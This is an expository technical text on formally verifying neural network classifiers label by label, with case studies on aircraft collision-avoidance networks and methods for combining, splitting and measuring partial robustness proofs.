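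The order of the labels can change with the size of the region. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a network given an image of a 7 assigns probabilities of 72% to 7, 15% to 3 and 6% to 9. With a small region, no other digit can reach 7's probability, so the list is empty. With a larger region, the list is 3, 9, 2. With an even larger one, 9 comes first and seven digits remain possible. In tests on six networks, labels earlier in the list usually had counterexamples more often than later ones. In one exception, the fourth label had them more often than the first, which Guo and colleagues attribute to loose bounds.

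Wan and colleagues measured the savings on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table shows their results for a network with 48 ReLUs, verified with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The L-infinity distances are apparently in brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and the times with ordering include the time spent sorting.

| Distance | Original time | Time with label ordering | Images proven robust |
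|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2 s | 2.3 s | 96 |
| 3 | 275.5 s | 71.0 s | 93 |
| 5 | 526.8 s | 348.5 s | 85 |
| 7 | 764.9 s | 692.7 s | 53 |
| 9 | 996.5 s | 972.1 s | 37 |
| 11 | 1,217.5 s | 1,211.3 s | 19 |

The paper's headline figure, a 36-fold speed-up, comes from the first row. By distance 7, the program cuts the running time by less than 10%, because it can no longer discard many labels.

Guo and colleagues report a larger maximum speed-up of 218 times, using DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, on a network with 5,704 ReLUs. The original program took 2,362 seconds for 100 images, and the new one took less than 11. But all 100 images were robust, so there were no counterexamples to find sooner by checking the labels in a good order. Almost all of the 11 seconds went on computing the bounds used to sort the labels. Those bounds already excluded nearly every label, so the speed-up comes from running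 a fast test before a slow one.

A third verifier, Neurify, already discards impossible labels, so Guo and colleagues attribute its whole improvement to the sorting. The largest speed-up was by a factor of 4.55. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, label ordering sometimes made Neurify slower, by 24% in the worst case. They suggest that slowdowns may occur because each label query can't reuse work from the previous one.

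Neurify stops after a fixed number of refinements, so label ordering also affected how many images it could prove robust. On the 48-ReLU network at distance 9, checking the labels in order raised that number from 25 to 30 and took slightly less time.

Both papers call their single-label guarantee "j-robustness", but Wan and colleagues use the term for the pairwise guarantee and Guo and colleagues use it for exclusion. In a label-by-label report, E would be violated under the pairwise definition and proven under the exclusion definition.

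### Batches of labels in current verifiers

Current verifiers avoid much of the repeated work by handling many labels at once. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* documents the settings of α,β-CROWN in MATLAB's 2026 release. By default, the verifier optimises its slopes for up to 32 target labels at a time, and GPU memory limits this number. All nine wrong digits fit in one batch, while the 99 wrong labels of CIFAR-100 need four. An optional setting, off by default, drops the labels that a quick first pass has proven before the slower slope optimisation begins. For the branch-and-bound stage, the initial list of parts can have as many entries as there are labels.

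Eager falsification is still in use. Ladner and colleagues list it among the ideas behind ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that entered the 2026 competition.

Such a program computes a separate bound for each label, but its usual output doesn't show these bounds. In a MathWorks example, the verifier checks 20 digit images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.01. It returns one word per image, with 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven. We can't tell from this whether an unproven image has one wrong label still open or all nine. We also can't tell how many other labels the verifier could have excluded for a violated image.

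We can recover some of this information by adding a step that subtracts each wrong label's score from the expected label's, so that the outputs are the margins. Li and colleagues describe a function that returns certified lower and upper bounds for every output of a computation, which can include ordinary arithmetic after the network. Each positive lower bound on a margin proves that the expected label scores higher than that wrong label. For the five-label network, one call could return lower bounds of 1, 0, −0.8 and −0.3, which proves this for B and leaves three labels for further work.

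### Stopping at the first counterexample

Someone who only wants to know whether a region is fully robust can stop at the first counterexample, since no later result can change the answer. So it makes sense to start with the label most likely to produce one. On the five-label network, the query for D returns the counterexample (1, 0), so the program can skip the other three queries.

For a label-by-label report, the same rule prevents us from getting the results we wanted. B and C are provable, but the program stops before checking them. Sorting by the likelihood of a violation makes this worse, because the labels most likely to be provable are checked last. A verifier that stops early can therefore report many regions only as "violated", even if it could have ruled out the most dangerous mistakes in all of them.

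The attack that runs before the proof has the same problem. In the MathWorks settings, α,β-CROWN first tries projected gradient descent with 64 random restarts and stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example. If the attack can target any wrong label, it tends to find the easiest mistake, which may not be one that is forbidden under the cost matrix. We therefore have to run the attack separately for each forbidden label, with that label as the only target.

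The programs of Wan, Guo and their colleagues are easy to adapt for a label report. When a query returns a counterexample, the program should record it and continue. It should also run the network on that input and save all the scores, since one counterexample can settle several pairwise queries. For example, the input (1, 0) settles the queries for both D and E.

The order of the remaining queries matters mainly when there is a time limit, since otherwise we run them all. With a limit, it makes sense to start with the label whose mistake would do the most harm according to the cost matrix. Each label also needs its own share of the time, or one difficult query can use it all up. DeepSafe's 12-hour limit applied to a whole cluster, so some of the labels it left open may have been easy to check but late in the queue.

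An efficient run on the five-label network would start with one pass of margin bounds, which proves B. An attack aimed at D then finds the input (1, 0), where E also outscores A, so the same input settles the pairwise query for E. The verifier then only has to prove C, by splitting on h₂, and answer the exclusion query for E, by comparing E with D. The report can then list B and C as proven, D as violated, and E as a label that can outscore A but that the network never predicts.

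## Combining label guarantees into a larger safety claim

Anyone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to combine the results for each label, like those for the five-label network, into one claim about the region. They then need to turn that claim into one about the system that acts on the predictions.

### When every wrong label is excluded

Let R be the region and e the expected label. Suppose that for each wrong label t we have proved either the pairwise guarantee or the exclusion guarantee on R. Pick any input x in R. There are finitely many labels, so some label has the highest score at x. It can't be a wrong label t, because either exclusion rules t out directly or the pairwise guarantee means that e outscores t at x. So e alone has the highest score at x. Since x was arbitrary, the classifier predicts e everywhere in R.

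The proofs can come from different methods. Interval bounds might exclude one label, and a long branch-and-bound search might exclude another. But all the proofs must concern the same region and network. Together they must exclude every output other than e, including unexpected ones, such as a label that hardly occurs in the training data.

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) use this argument as a procedure in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. For each box of aircraft encounters, they query every advisory other than the expected one. The procedure returns "false" as soon as one query is satisfiable, and "true" if it reaches the end of the list. The printed version would also return "true" after a timeout, so anyone who copies it should add a third answer for that case. This didn't affect their results, since every query eventually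 finished.

### Mixed results

With three possible outcomes for each label, the rule for full robustness is:

1. If any query produced an input in R that the classifier really misclassifies, full robustness is violated.
2. Otherwise, if any label is unresolved, full robustness is unresolved.
3. Otherwise, full robustness is proven.

If a verifier proves that eight of the nine incorrect labels can't win anywhere in an MNIST region, but times out on the ninth without finding a misclassification, the region is unresolved because the ninth label might still win somewhere in it. The eight proofs don't make that less likely by any amount we can calculate.

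### The labels that remain possible

The individual proofs remain valid even if full robustness fails. Let P be the set of labels that we haven't excluded on R. By the same argument as before, the network's prediction at every input in R is in P. For the five-label network, P is {A, D}. If we had run only pairwise queries, E would still be in P, because E can outscore A.

P may contain labels that the network never predicts, because an unresolved label stays in P until the verifier excludes it. More computing time can therefore make P smaller.

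We can also combine these sets across regions. Suppose P is {green, yellow} on one region and {green, red} on another. Where the regions overlap, the prediction must belong to both sets, so it is always green. Over the two regions together, it can be green, yellow or red.

If the system behaves safely at every input in R under every label in P, then it is safe on R. We don't need to know which of those labels the classifier will choose. In their 2018 white paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues show how such a proof fits together for an emergency braking system. The car must stop within 3 seconds when the traffic light is red. They divide this requirement into two contracts:

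- If the classifier outputs "red", the brakes stop the car within 3 seconds.
- On each proven region around images of a red light, the classifier outputs "red".

Together, the contracts imply that the car stops for every image in those regions. Suppose the verifier could exclude only "green" on one region, so P is {red, yellow}. The braking contract doesn't cover "yellow", so the proof fails there. We can repair it by proving that the car also stops within 3 seconds if the classifier outputs "yellow" or switches between "red" and "yellow".

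Switching between labels matters because many systems classify a new input at least once a second. Suppose an aircraft could avoid an intruder by turning steadily left or steadily right, and P is {weak left, weak right}. Either advisory is safe if the classifier keeps giving it. But if the classifier alternates between them, the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. The system must therefore be safe under every sequence of labels that the sets allow.

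Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate which labels a system can tolerate in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They group these estimates into three headings and three positions, which gives nine possible outputs. A controller then turns the aircraft left, turns it right or keeps it straight.

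They leave the network out of the analysis and allow any output. They then work backwards from the failures (more than 8 metres from the centre line, or more than 35 degrees off course) to find which outputs are acceptable in each true state. If the aircraft is far to the right and heading further right, only three of the nine outputs are acceptable, because only those three make the controller turn left. Two of them are wrong about the position or heading, but the error is harmless. If the aircraft is far to the right but roughly parallel to the centre line, six outputs are acceptable, and the other three would cause a right turn.

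These lists can supply the forbidden sets for a certification. For images taken in a given state, we forbid every output that isn't on that state's list. If a proof covers all the images the camera can produce, the system is safe under any sequence of outputs, at least in the simplified model of the controller and aircraft. The method can handle many labels. A similar calculation with 303 possible outputs took 82 seconds.

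Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network and camera satisfy these lists, so they suggest using the lists for testing and training. They also built a monitor that checks the sequence of outputs while the system runs. For both versions of the network they tried, the probability that the outputs would violate the monitor's conditions approached 1 as the run got longer. A system with this monitor would therefore need a way to respond safely to alarms.

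### How combinations go wrong

Suppose the verifier excludes red within 0.03 of an image of a green light and yellow within 0.05, using the same distance metric for both. The classifier is then verified as fully robust only up to 0.03, because between 0.03 and 0.05 the verifier has excluded yellow but not red. Reporting the robust radius as 0.05, or as the average of 0.04, would hide the fact that red, the more dangerous mistake, has not been excluded beyond 0.03.

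The combined guarantee holds only where all the regions overlap. If the regions have the same centre and distance measure, the overlap is the region with the smallest radius. The overlap of an L2 region and an L-infinity region is the set of inputs that lie in both. Regions with different centres may not overlap.

We can't combine proofs for different versions of a network. Suppose we exclude red for version 1, retrain the network, and exclude yellow for version 2. Version 2 may still predict red. Rounding the weights to save memory or changing how the program scales its inputs also creates a new version. A simple precaution is to store a cryptographic hash of the network file with each result and combine only results with the same hash.

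Some systems are built with several networks. ACAS Xu has 45 and chooses between them based on the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation. A proof that one network never advises "strong right" in some situation covers only the encounters in which the system uses that network. To make the claim for every previous advisory, we need proofs for five networks at each relevant time to loss of vertical separation.

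Regions can also leave gaps in the input space. Balls around test inputs, for example, usually leave most of it uncovered. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe a collision-avoidance design that guarantees correct outputs at every point of a grid, but only at those points. They run each network on every grid point and store the points where it disagrees with the original lookup table. In operation, the system checks the stored points first and uses the network for all other inputs. Each of the 40 horizontal networks has 53,792 grid points, and each of the nine vertical ones has about 4 million. On their own, the horizontal networks are correct at an average of 99.65% of their grid points, and the vertical ones at 97.77%.

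Real encounters usually fall between grid points, so the system rounds them to the nearest one. Rounding makes its advice predictable but doesn't show that the advice is right for the actual encounter. The original systems interpolate between grid points instead and may give different advice. Christensen and colleagues leave guarantees between grid points to future work. They also describe a 2021 design that verified 304,000 whole boxes of inputs, but only for fixed speeds and encounters in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation.

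### Adding statistical error rates

Certificates based on random sampling, such as those from randomized smoothing, have a small probability of being false. Suppose we rule out nine wrong labels with separate certificates, each with an error probability of at most 0.001. The claim of full robustness depends on all nine, so its error probability can be as high as their sum, 0.009. This limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the limit is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.00896, which is only slightly lower. To keep the total error probability to at most 0.001, we can run each certificate at 0.001/9, or about 0.00011.

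Error probabilities also add across regions. If we certify 1,000 images with a total error probability of 0.001 each, we should expect at most one false certificate on average. But the union bound on the probability of at least one false certificate is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which guarantees nothing. To claim that all 1,000 are correct with an error probability of 0.001, we need each of the 9,000 label certificates to have an error probability of about 0.0000001.

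The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, lowering the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0000001 takes about 2.3 times as many samples for the same precision.

Each of these figures is the probability that random sampling produces a false certificate. They don't measure how often the classifier makes mistakes. Deterministic proofs add nothing to the total, so if we prove six labels with a sound verifier and certify three by sampling at 0.001 each, the probability that at least one certificate is false is at most 0.003.

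### Combining models that vote

Guarantees can also be combined across several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called EnsembleCert. It protects against an attacker who can change up to r labels in the training data, for example by marking some photographs of cats as dogs, but can't alter the images. The guarantee is that the retrained system gives the same prediction for a particular test input whichever labels the attacker changes.

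The defence divides the training data into parts without using the labels, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote. Each changed label affects only one model, so the attacker has to change enough votes to alter the result. An earlier certificate by Levine and Feizi assumes that a single changed label can turn any model's vote. EnsembleCert instead calculates how many labels the attacker must change to make each model vote for each class, then finds the fewest label changes that would change the winner.

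For example, suppose five models vote 4 to 1 for green over red. An attacker has to switch two green votes to red to change the result. If switching the four green votes would take 3, 8, 10 and 20 label changes respectively, the smallest successful attack needs 3 + 8 = 11 changes, so the result is guaranteed for up to 10. The earlier certificate would guarantee it for only one.

With more classes, the attacker has more options. Moving a vote from the leader to a challenger narrows the gap between them by two votes. Moving one from the leader to a third class, or from a third class to the challenger, narrows it by one. EnsembleCert has to find the set of changes, at most one per model, that closes the gap with the least total effort from the attacker. This is a form of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it for each challenger grows with the square of the number of models.

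The calculation checks only whether the challenger overtakes the leader, although a third class might end up with more votes than either. The pairwise and exclusion guarantees differ in the same way. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that ignoring third classes doesn't affect the final certificate, which uses the challenger that needs the fewest changes to overtake the leader. If a third class wins, it needs no more changes than the original challenger. For one particular challenger, though, the calculation may underestimate how many changes the attacker needs, so the targeted guarantee is valid but may be weaker than necessary.

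To calculate the cost of turning each model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly use infinitely wide neural networks, which are mathematically equivalent to simpler models called kernel methods. For one of these methods, with two classes and suitable settings, the prediction is the sign of

Σ yᵢQᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, written as +1 or −1, and Qᵢ measures the example's similarity to the test input. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one after another, until the sum changes sign. With more than two classes, the exact cost for each model is hard to compute, so they use a lower bound, which keeps the certificate valid.

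The results suggest that using fewer models can strengthen the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert guaranteed predictions against a median of 219 label changes with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified test images and come from strongly regularised models, whose training limits how closely they fit the data. With weak regularisation, using more models improved the guarantee.

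In several experiments, one model trained on all the data had a better guarantee than a group of voting models. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had certified predictions at 1,000 label changes (2% of the training set), whereas Levine and Feizi's evaluation certified none beyond 500.

These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network, the difference from the kernel method shrinks with width but doesn't disappear. An EnsembleCert guarantee also can't simply be combined with a guarantee about changed inputs, because changing the training labels produces a different network, and a proof about small image changes applies only to the original one.

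### From advisories to collisions

In collision avoidance, researchers have derived the label queries from the safety of the whole system. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) studies a simplified system that tells an aircraft to climb, descend or limit its vertical speed. The system has nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. A near-collision occurs when an intruder aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

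An advisory is "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder by then switching to a strong climb or descent. If an encounter starts in a state with a safeable advisory, and the network always chooses a safeable advisory when one exists, then the aircraft avoids the intruder. For each advisory, the researchers therefore took the states where that advisory isn't safeable but another one is, and checked whether the network ever chooses the unsafeable one there. These checks are exclusion queries, with a different region for each label.

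The regions have curved edges, so Julian and colleagues replaced them with slightly larger, straight-edged regions that Reluplex could handle. They divided these into small slices and ran 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4% (the paper gives 9.14%, apparently a slip). In a separate test, using smaller regions or finer straight segments didn't change the number of counterexamples.

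In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict". But 23 of the 65 permitted combinations of previous and new advisory had none. For example, when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", Reluplex found no case in which the network wrongly advised "do not descend".

A counterexample shows that the safety argument fails, but it doesn't prove that the aircraft will collide. Some counterexamples were clearly serious, such as a "clear of conflict" advisory shortly before a collision. Many others lay on the boundary between two advisories. In some places, the states where climbing is unsafe meet the states where descending is unsafe at a single point. To pass, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, which is too much to expect of an approximation. Julian and colleagues suggest excluding the states where only one advisory is safeable,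 although they hadn't yet shown that this would still guarantee safety. Their analysis also leaves out pilot delay.

Irfan and colleagues examined a prototype for small drones in two ways. Its 50 networks replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table and give the same advice in 94.4% of the table's states. The researchers first measured the networks' robustness. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes, so the expected labels came from the table, not the networks. If a box contained a counterexample, they split it into smaller boxes and checked those, stopping when each side was 5% of that input's full range. The robust share is the fraction of the volume proven robust.

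They checked 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, from 45 networks. The other five networks could be replaced by a constant "clear of conflict" output. The median robust share was 99.66% and the mean was 97.68%. The share was above 95% for 41 networks but only 67.03% for the worst. These figures exclude the space between boxes, where the advisory changes and where mistakes are most likely. The boxes also have curved edges in the networks' coordinates, so the researchers checked slightly smaller regions with straight edges.

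They then studied the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. They adapted a method that Julian and Kochenderfer had applied to two open-source systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The method divides all possible encounters into small cells and uses a verifier to find which advisories the network could give in each cell, which is the set P from earlier. It then calculates where the aircraft could be one second later under each of those advisories and marks every cell they could reach. It repeats this until it reaches a near-collision or finds no new cells. Because it follows every possible advisory at every step, it also covers switching between them.

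The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells because the method assumes that an aircraft that reaches any part of a cell could be anywhere in it. With 34.6 million cells, Irfan and colleagues proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same altitude. The closed loop was therefore safe even though the networks were not robust everywhere. A wrong advisory in a small region may do no harm, or the system may correct it a second later.

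The proof assumes that the drone flies at 186 feet per second and turns at exactly the advised rate, and that the intruder flies at 142 feet per second and never turns. When the researchers allowed errors of 0.1 degrees per second in both aircraft's turn rates, the guaranteed separation fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it was 475 feet, below the required 500, so they could no longer prove safety. The original table did worse, with guaranteed separations of 781 feet with no error, 410 feet at 0.1 degrees per second and 280 feet at 0.2. A network that matched the table perfectly would therefore have been harder to prove safe.

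The rate for strong turns is also inconsistent, at 3 degrees per second in the system description and 3.5 in the closed-loop model. If the analysis used 3.5, the proof is for a drone that turns faster than the one described, and the difference is larger than the 0.2-degree error at which the proof failed.

Assumptions about speed can matter just as much. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight. Their method rounds the networks' inputs to a grid, works backwards from near-collisions, and tests any dangerous path it finds on the original networks. It usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near-collision. In one case, the system turned the aircraft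 back when it was already moving away from the intruder's path. Katz and colleagues had proved several properties of these networks, but their proofs covered single advisories, not the path that results from a series of them.

Bak and Tran took about a minute to prove the rounded system safe at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They also proved it safe for every intruder speed when the aircraft using the system flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But they found a near-collision with the original networks at 964 feet per second. The small-drone proof concerns different networks, so this result doesn't refute it, but that proof covers only one of the 72 pairs of speeds in the drone's lookup table.

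## What can be claimed when a check does not finish

When a verifier stops without an answer, the target label stays on the list of labels the network might predict in the region, but this is not evidence of a violation. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses test cases that are known to be robust because they were constructed that way. α,β-CROWN certified many of these cases but began to time out as they got harder, and two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, timed out on more of them.

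An unfinished run may still have proved the property on part of the region. To use that partial proof, we need to know why the run stopped and which inputs it had covered.

### Reasons for a missing answer

| Reason | What it implies | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out | The search was unfinished | More time if the bounds were still improving, otherwise smaller regions or another method |
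| Memory ran out | More time alone won't help | Smaller batches, a larger machine, or parts of the region one after another |
| The bound was too loose | An incomplete method finished, and repeating it will give the same result | Tighter bounds, or branch and bound |
| The network is unsupported | The verifier never analysed it | Another verifier, or a provably equivalent network built from supported operations |
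| The query never started | The overall time limit expired first | Run it |

The status a verifier reports may not match the real reason it failed to finish. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight verifiers for ordinary C programs on 912 tasks made from neural network code, with 900 seconds of processor time per task. Of the 7,296 runs, 86% gave no verdict: 2,704 timed out, 1,059 ran out of memory, 1,361 returned "unknown" and 1,154 returned an error. But the verifier CBMC reports a timeout as an error, and several tools print "unknown" or "error" when they meet a mathematical function they don't support. Another verifier, 2LS, returned "unknown" 894 times and timed out only four times, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped it much. Reading the log before buying more computing time is therefore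 worthwhile.

Dedicated neural network verifiers can fail to finish far less often. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), α,β-CROWN had 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and timed out on 1% of the cases for MNIST and 5% of the cases for an aircraft-taxiing network. The paper's robustness figures exclude cases without a definite answer.

Changing the method can help more than extending the time limit. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues tested this on 44 ordinary programs in *Conditional Model Checking* (2011). One analysis, limited to ten seconds per program, solved 35 in 230 seconds total. With a limit of 15 minutes per program, it solved only two more and took 3,300 seconds. The ten-second run followed by a different analysis solved all 44 in 790 seconds.

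### Splitting the region

If a verifier can't exclude a label on the whole region, we can cut the region into parts and check each one. Even when the label is violated, we may still be able to exclude it on some parts. On the five-label network, D wins at (1, 0), so no verifier can exclude it on the whole square. If we cut the square into quarters, A beats D by at least 0.7 throughout the two upper quarters, where x₂ is at least 0.5. Both lower quarters contain counterexamples. Cutting each of those into four gives eight smaller squares, and A always beats D on three of them. Together with the upper quarters, this excludes D on 69% of the square. Further cuts can bring this close to 89% but no higher, because D wins on the remaining 11%.

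Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, automate the process in the verifier Marabou. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, works as follows:

1. Divide the query into N₀ parts and give each the same time limit.
2. Run the solver on each part. If it finds a counterexample, stop and return SAT.
3. If it returns UNSAT, that part is finished.
4. If it times out, divide the part into N smaller ones, multiply their time limit by F, and add them to the queue.
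5. When the queue is empty, return UNSAT.

In their main experiments, N₀ was the number of processors, N was 4 and F was 1.5. To find out how much of a region is provable, we should change step 2 so that the program records the counterexample and continues with the other parts.

Calls that time out are largely wasted, but Wu and colleagues prove that they make up less than 1/N of all calls when the query is unsatisfiable. The algorithm starts with N₀ calls, and each timeout adds N more, so a completed run with t timeouts has made N₀ + Nt calls. The fraction that timed out is t/(N₀ + Nt), which is less than 1/N. With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls time out.

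The theorem limits the share of calls that time out, but not the share of computing time they use. Suppose eight parts each time out after 100 seconds, and the 32 smaller parts they are split into then take one second each. Only 20% of the calls timed out, but they used 96% of the computing time. The theorem also doesn't apply to an interrupted run. If we had stopped this one after the first eight calls, all of them would have been timeouts.

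We can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. Wu and colleagues compared the two with a one-hour limit per query. Runs with splitting used eight processors, compared with one for runs without it.

| Queries | Solved without splitting | Solved by splitting inputs | Solved by splitting ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 180 queries | 141 | 175 | 170 |
| Aircraft taxiing from camera images, 200 queries | 175 | 144 | 181 |
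| MNIST with one target label, 300 queries | 151 | 97 | 203 |

Splitting the input range works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. On images it did worse than no splitting, even with eight times as many processors, because halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds fixes few ReLUs as active or inactive. Wu and colleagues also found that a badly chosen subquery can take as long as the original query, or longer.

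Whether we split inputs or ReLUs also affects what we can report if the run doesn't finish. Splitting inputs leaves a list of boxes, which are easy to describe and measure. Splitting ReLUs leaves sets such as "all inputs for which neuron 17 is active", whose shape and size are hard to work out. For images, splitting ReLUs solves more queries but may leave less usable information about the ones it doesn't solve.

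### Reusing work from related queries

Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a way to reuse some of the work from earlier queries. During branch and bound, the verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that it has proved contain no counterexample. It can safely reuse a conflict in a later query if that query concerns the same network, its region lies inside the earlier query's region, and its set of forbidden outputs lies inside the earlier query's set.

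The parts of a split region always meet these conditions. On 491 queries that needed splitting, from a project to certify a spacecraft-docking controller, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and solved the two queries that the ordinary method had left open. In a search for the largest robust radius around an MNIST image, a query can reuse conflicts only from larger radii. Reuse reduced the average time there from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

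The same conditions determine which conflicts we can share between labels. Conflicts from the query for red don't carry over to the query for yellow, because yellow can outscore green where red doesn't. But the forbidden outputs of a joint query include those of every single-label query, so conflicts from a joint query that timed out remain valid when we check the labels separately. On the five-label network, a joint query could record that no label beats A when h₂ is inactive, so each separate query would only need to search the other half of the square. Conflicts also carry over from a label's pairwise query to its exclusion query, which has the same constraints and more.

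### What a proven part establishes

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks whether a network gives the same answer for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race. It divides the possible inputs into parts and combines the results as in branch and bound, so one counterexample disproves the property for the whole region, and a full proof requires proving every part. It also reports each proven part as a partial certificate for that part only. We can do the same for label queries.

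A violation may still exist in the unproven parts, however many others are proven. One of Biswas and Rajan's networks predicts whether a bank's customer will open a term deposit. They divided its inputs into 510 parts and ran Fairify for 30 minutes, with a limit of 100 seconds per attempt. Fairify proved 16 parts, failed to resolve seven and never reached the other 487, and it found no violations. They then ran it for an hour with smaller parts and a longer limit for each, and it found violations in four of the smaller parts.

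Three of the 16 proofs apply only to reduced versions of the original network. To make a query easier, Fairify removes neurons that are provably inactive in the part it is checking, which doesn't affect the result there. If the query still doesn't finish, Fairify also removes neurons that were inactive in a simulation but might not always be. The three proofs depend on this second step, and Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the resulting networks instead of the original.

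Their "coverage" figure counts every part with a definite answer, including parts that contain violations. One credit-scoring network has a coverage of 13.43%, or 27 of 201 parts, and all 27 contain a violation. They also describe 19 of their 25 networks as verified within 30 minutes, but all 19 turned out to be unfair.

### Measuring the proven part

The simplest measure for a region divided into boxes is the proven share of its volume, such as the 69% for label D. It weights all inputs equally, although some may occur far more often than others. Nothing is proven about D where x₂ is below 0.25, so if 90% of the network's inputs in operation fall there, the proof covers at most the other 10%. The drone study's median of 99.66% was also a share of volume, so we can't read it as the share of encounters covered by a proof.

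The problem is much worse for images. Consider an L-infinity region of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image, and a smaller region of radius 0.09 inside it. The smaller region has 0.9^784 of the volume, or about one part in 10³⁶, because a random point in the larger region almost certainly changes some pixel by more than 0.09. A verifier could therefore prove the property on practically 100% of the volume without covering any image in which every pixel changes by 0.09 or less, such as a slightly brighter or darker copy of the original. Conversely, a proof for the smaller region would be valuable even though it covers almost none of the volume.

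The share of probability weights each part by how often its inputs occur. We can estimate it by recording inputs during operation and counting how many fall inside proven parts. If 900 of 1,000 independent inputs fall inside them, the estimate is 90%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The estimate holds only while operating conditions stay the same. It doesn't help against an attacker, who can choose inputs from the other 10%.

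For a ball around one input, we can report the largest proven radius for each target label and the smallest radius at which we found a counterexample. Suppose the verifier excludes red at 0.03, times out at 0.05 and finds a counterexample at 0.08. The true limit lies between 0.03 and 0.08. The verifier may go on to try radii below 0.05, but the timeout doesn't show that red can win at 0.05.

The fourth measure is the best proven lower bound on the margin. The branch-and-bound procedure in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) keeps a list of unsolved parts and returns "unknown" if any remain when time runs out. In such a procedure, the lowest bound among the unsolved parts also holds for the whole region, because the bounds on the solved parts are all positive.

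A negative lower bound on the margin can still be useful because it limits how confidently the network can make the mistake. If the margin is never below −0.3, the target's score never exceeds the expected label's by more than 0.3, so the target's probability after softmax is at most 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%. An attack can give an upper bound on the minimum margin by finding inputs where the margin is small. For label C, the linear bound of 0 and the margin of 0.5 at (0, 0) would put the true minimum between 0 and 0.5, even without a split.

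Margins aren't comparable between networks, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its margins by ten without changing any prediction. A bound close to zero doesn't mean a proof is nearly complete, since the last few parts may be the hardest.

### Mapping the safe part by sampling

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) try to find every input in a region on which a property holds, a problem they call AllDNN-Verification. An exact method would keep splitting the region until each part was entirely safe or entirely in violation, calling a verifier on every part. The problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Researchers generally believe this is much harder than deciding whether one solution exists.

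Their approximate method, ε-ProVe, replaces the verifier with random sampling. For a label query, it would work like this:

1. Draw n random inputs from a box and compute the margin at each.
2. If no margin is negative, mark the box as safe. If all are negative, mark it as unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in half and test both halves.
4. Stop at a minimum box size and leave any remaining boxes out of the safe set.

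If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violates the property, the probability that all n samples miss the violations is less than Rⁿ. Marzari and colleagues used R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, which gives a probability of about 0.000000024. They claim 99.9% confidence that violations fill at most 0.5% of each box marked safe. Their calculation counts only the boxes that the method returns, but every box it tests is another chance for this error. By the union bound, 3,500 samples per box are enough for about 40,000 tests at that confidence level.

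A second guarantee is that if the truly safe volume consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the minimum width ε, the method finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of that volume, where d is the number of inputs. With k = 10, the guaranteed share is 64% for two inputs, 33% for five and less than 1% for 22.

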